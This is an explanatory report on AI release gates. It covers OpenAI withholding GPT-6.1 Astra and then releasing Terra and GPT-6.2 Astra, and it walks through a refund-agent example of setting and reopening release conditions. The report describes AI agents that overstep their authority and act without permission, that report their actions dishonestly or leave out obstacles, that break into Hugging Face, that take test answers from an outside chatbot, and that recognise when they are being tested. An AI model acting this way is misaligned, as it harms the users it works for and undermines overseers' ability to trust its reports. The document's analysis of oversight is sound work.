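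The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block hacking) switched off. The study therefore describes the model without one of its main safeguards and does not show how often the public product attacks anyone. It is important evidence about how much the release depends on the classifiers, which need attack tests of their own.

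The study seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but both could be correct. A more skilful model might complete more attacks without attempting more, and the two organisations used different tasks. Someone deciding on a release should give more weight to the institute's result for tasks that resemble hacking exercises and to OpenAI's for ordinary programming, but neither result removes the need to limit what the agent can access.

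OpenAI also believes that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it bases this on retrospective tests against an attack it already knew about.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

On the day the institute published its study, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* says more plainly that the model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

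Jain said that the model did better than earlier ones on "laziness", meaning that it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Averaging the results could have let this gain offset the overstepping. OpenAI instead treated scope and honest reporting as gates, which are requirements that gains elsewhere cannot offset.

Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authority. An agent that finds a database locked can stop and ask, or it can look for a way around the lock. Training that rewards persistence could encourage overreach as well as legitimate effort. If so, the two measurements are not independent, and a rise in persistence is a good reason to test again whether the agent stays within its authority.

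The faults also affect how much a deployer can trust other evidence. If an agent reports checking a customer's order when it has not, its log will look compliant. An assessor would then need records from the order database, because the agent's account is also being tested.

Jain's statement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an independent assessor would have set the same threshold. The decision also covered only public release. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. Internal use needs its own claim and gates, especially since the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test.

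OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models at about the same time, but that followed a separate incident in which a different model got answers from an outside chatbot during a test.

### Releases in October and November

In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model from the same generation, to most of its paying customers. Help Net Security reports that Terra also meets the Critical threshold and keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. Refusing to release one model does not automatically rule out releasing others from its generation, so the decision to release Terra is not inconsistent. But improving on a predecessor is a weaker standard than passing a release gate, because the predecessor may have performed poorly.

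On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra to replace the withheld model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training shortly before the launch and had cut off its models' internet access.

The new model's results are mixed on the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also worsened in some respects, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. It showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes good results on staying within scope somewhat less reassuring.

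These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work much more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did and still be slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. In that case, OpenAI could have applied the same standard in both months, or it could have lowered the standard. A published release threshold, such as a maximum share of test tasks in which the model may conceal an obstacle, would let outsiders see which happened.

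### Who sets the gates, and who can move them

For these models, OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and made the decision. Much of the law allows this. California's SB 53, for example, mostly holds developers to plans they wrote themselves. It is reasonable for developers to propose the release conditions because they know their systems best, but less reasonable for nobody else to be able to check those conditions.

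Commercial pressure could affect a gate before or after testing. A company can set a lenient limit at the start, reinterpret a vague one, or change the test until the system passes. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares. The timing gave OpenAI a motive to release the model quickly, but it does not show that the motive changed the decision.

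The September refusal is evidence on the other side. According to Vanguard, OpenAI confirmed it one day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new flagship model. But OpenAI also faced lawsuits and public anger over its agents' break-ins, and releasing a model known to overstep its authority could have been very expensive. The refusal may show that the safety team had real power, but it could also mean that OpenAI expected a release to cost more than a delay.

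The refund agent example suggests a workable way to divide responsibility. The finance manager, who is responsible for fraud losses, sets the $100 limit. The team that built the agent supplies the evidence. Someone outside that team decides whether the evidence meets the limit, because builders whose bonuses depend on a March launch may be inclined to accept $150 as close enough.

A shop might have a good reason to run an agent that narrowly fails a gate, for instance if a flood has closed its call centre and customers would otherwise get no help. Someone senior to the launch team should grant any such exception in writing, with the failed result, the reason, any extra safeguards and an end date. Nobody at the shop can grant an exception to consumer law, however. If exceptions become routine, the shop should change the gate openly and explain why, because a limit that managers waive every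 month doesn't protect customers.

### Events that should reopen a decision

A release decision applies to the system and the use that the assessors examined, so a change to either can invalidate it. The change log in the Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) records that OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark on 22 September because the earlier tests had been set up wrongly. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. When a result is corrected, assessors should revisit any gate that relied on the old one, even though the model has not changed.

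On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works continuously has more time to drift from its instructions and more chances to encounter hostile material than a chatbot that answers one question. Results for GPT-6 Astra apply in part to dots, but claims about short conversations do not cover continuous operation.

New evidence from outside should also prompt a review. The UK institute's study gave OpenAI and its customers a reason to check whether the classifiers were working in every product that used Astra, although it did not prove that the model's release was wrong. Any customer that had switched off a safeguard for convenience had more reason to check.

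The shop should reopen its decision if:

- the supplier changes the model, or the shop changes the instructions, tools or approval screen;
- weekly refunds rise sharply without a matching rise in lost or broken goods;
- someone reports a new way of defrauding similar agents;
- the law on refunds changes;
- staff discover that the logs used in testing were incomplete or wrong.

The shop does not always have to repeat every assessment. A change in refund law doesn't affect the robustness results, but a new model puts almost all of the results in doubt. While the shop investigates, it can restrict the agent's permissions, for example by letting it answer questions but not request payments. The shop should decide on this fallback before release, because a busy shop that has dismissed its refund staff may be unable to switch the agent off.

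### Useful systems that fail a gate

One objection to strict gates is that they keep useful systems from people who would benefit. The unaided refund agent would pay most honest customers within seconds, at any hour. Under the narrower claim, they have to wait for an employee, and the shop pays for four hours of work a day. The losses can be even greater when a gate blocks a more dangerous system. For example, a model that finds security flaws could help a hospital repair them before criminals exploit them. These losses are easy to overlook because people see the failed test but not the benefits the system would have brought.

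Narrowing the claim can recover much of the benefit. OpenAI gave vetted defenders the Astra functions that it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. The shop could similarly let the agent pay unaided when the courier's record confirms that a parcel is lost, and send only the remaining customer claims to an employee. The forged notice would be useless, and many honest customers would get their money at once. The narrower claim is new, so the shop would still have to test whether a fraudster can cause a false entry in the courier's records.

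Narrowing a release works best when the danger is confined to one function or group of users. Hacking can be separated from writing reports fairly easily, though not perfectly. Overstepping and misreporting could occur in almost any task an agent performs, which may be why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether instead of blocking a few topics. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model without tools, but customers who wanted an agent for long professional projects would have had little use for that version.
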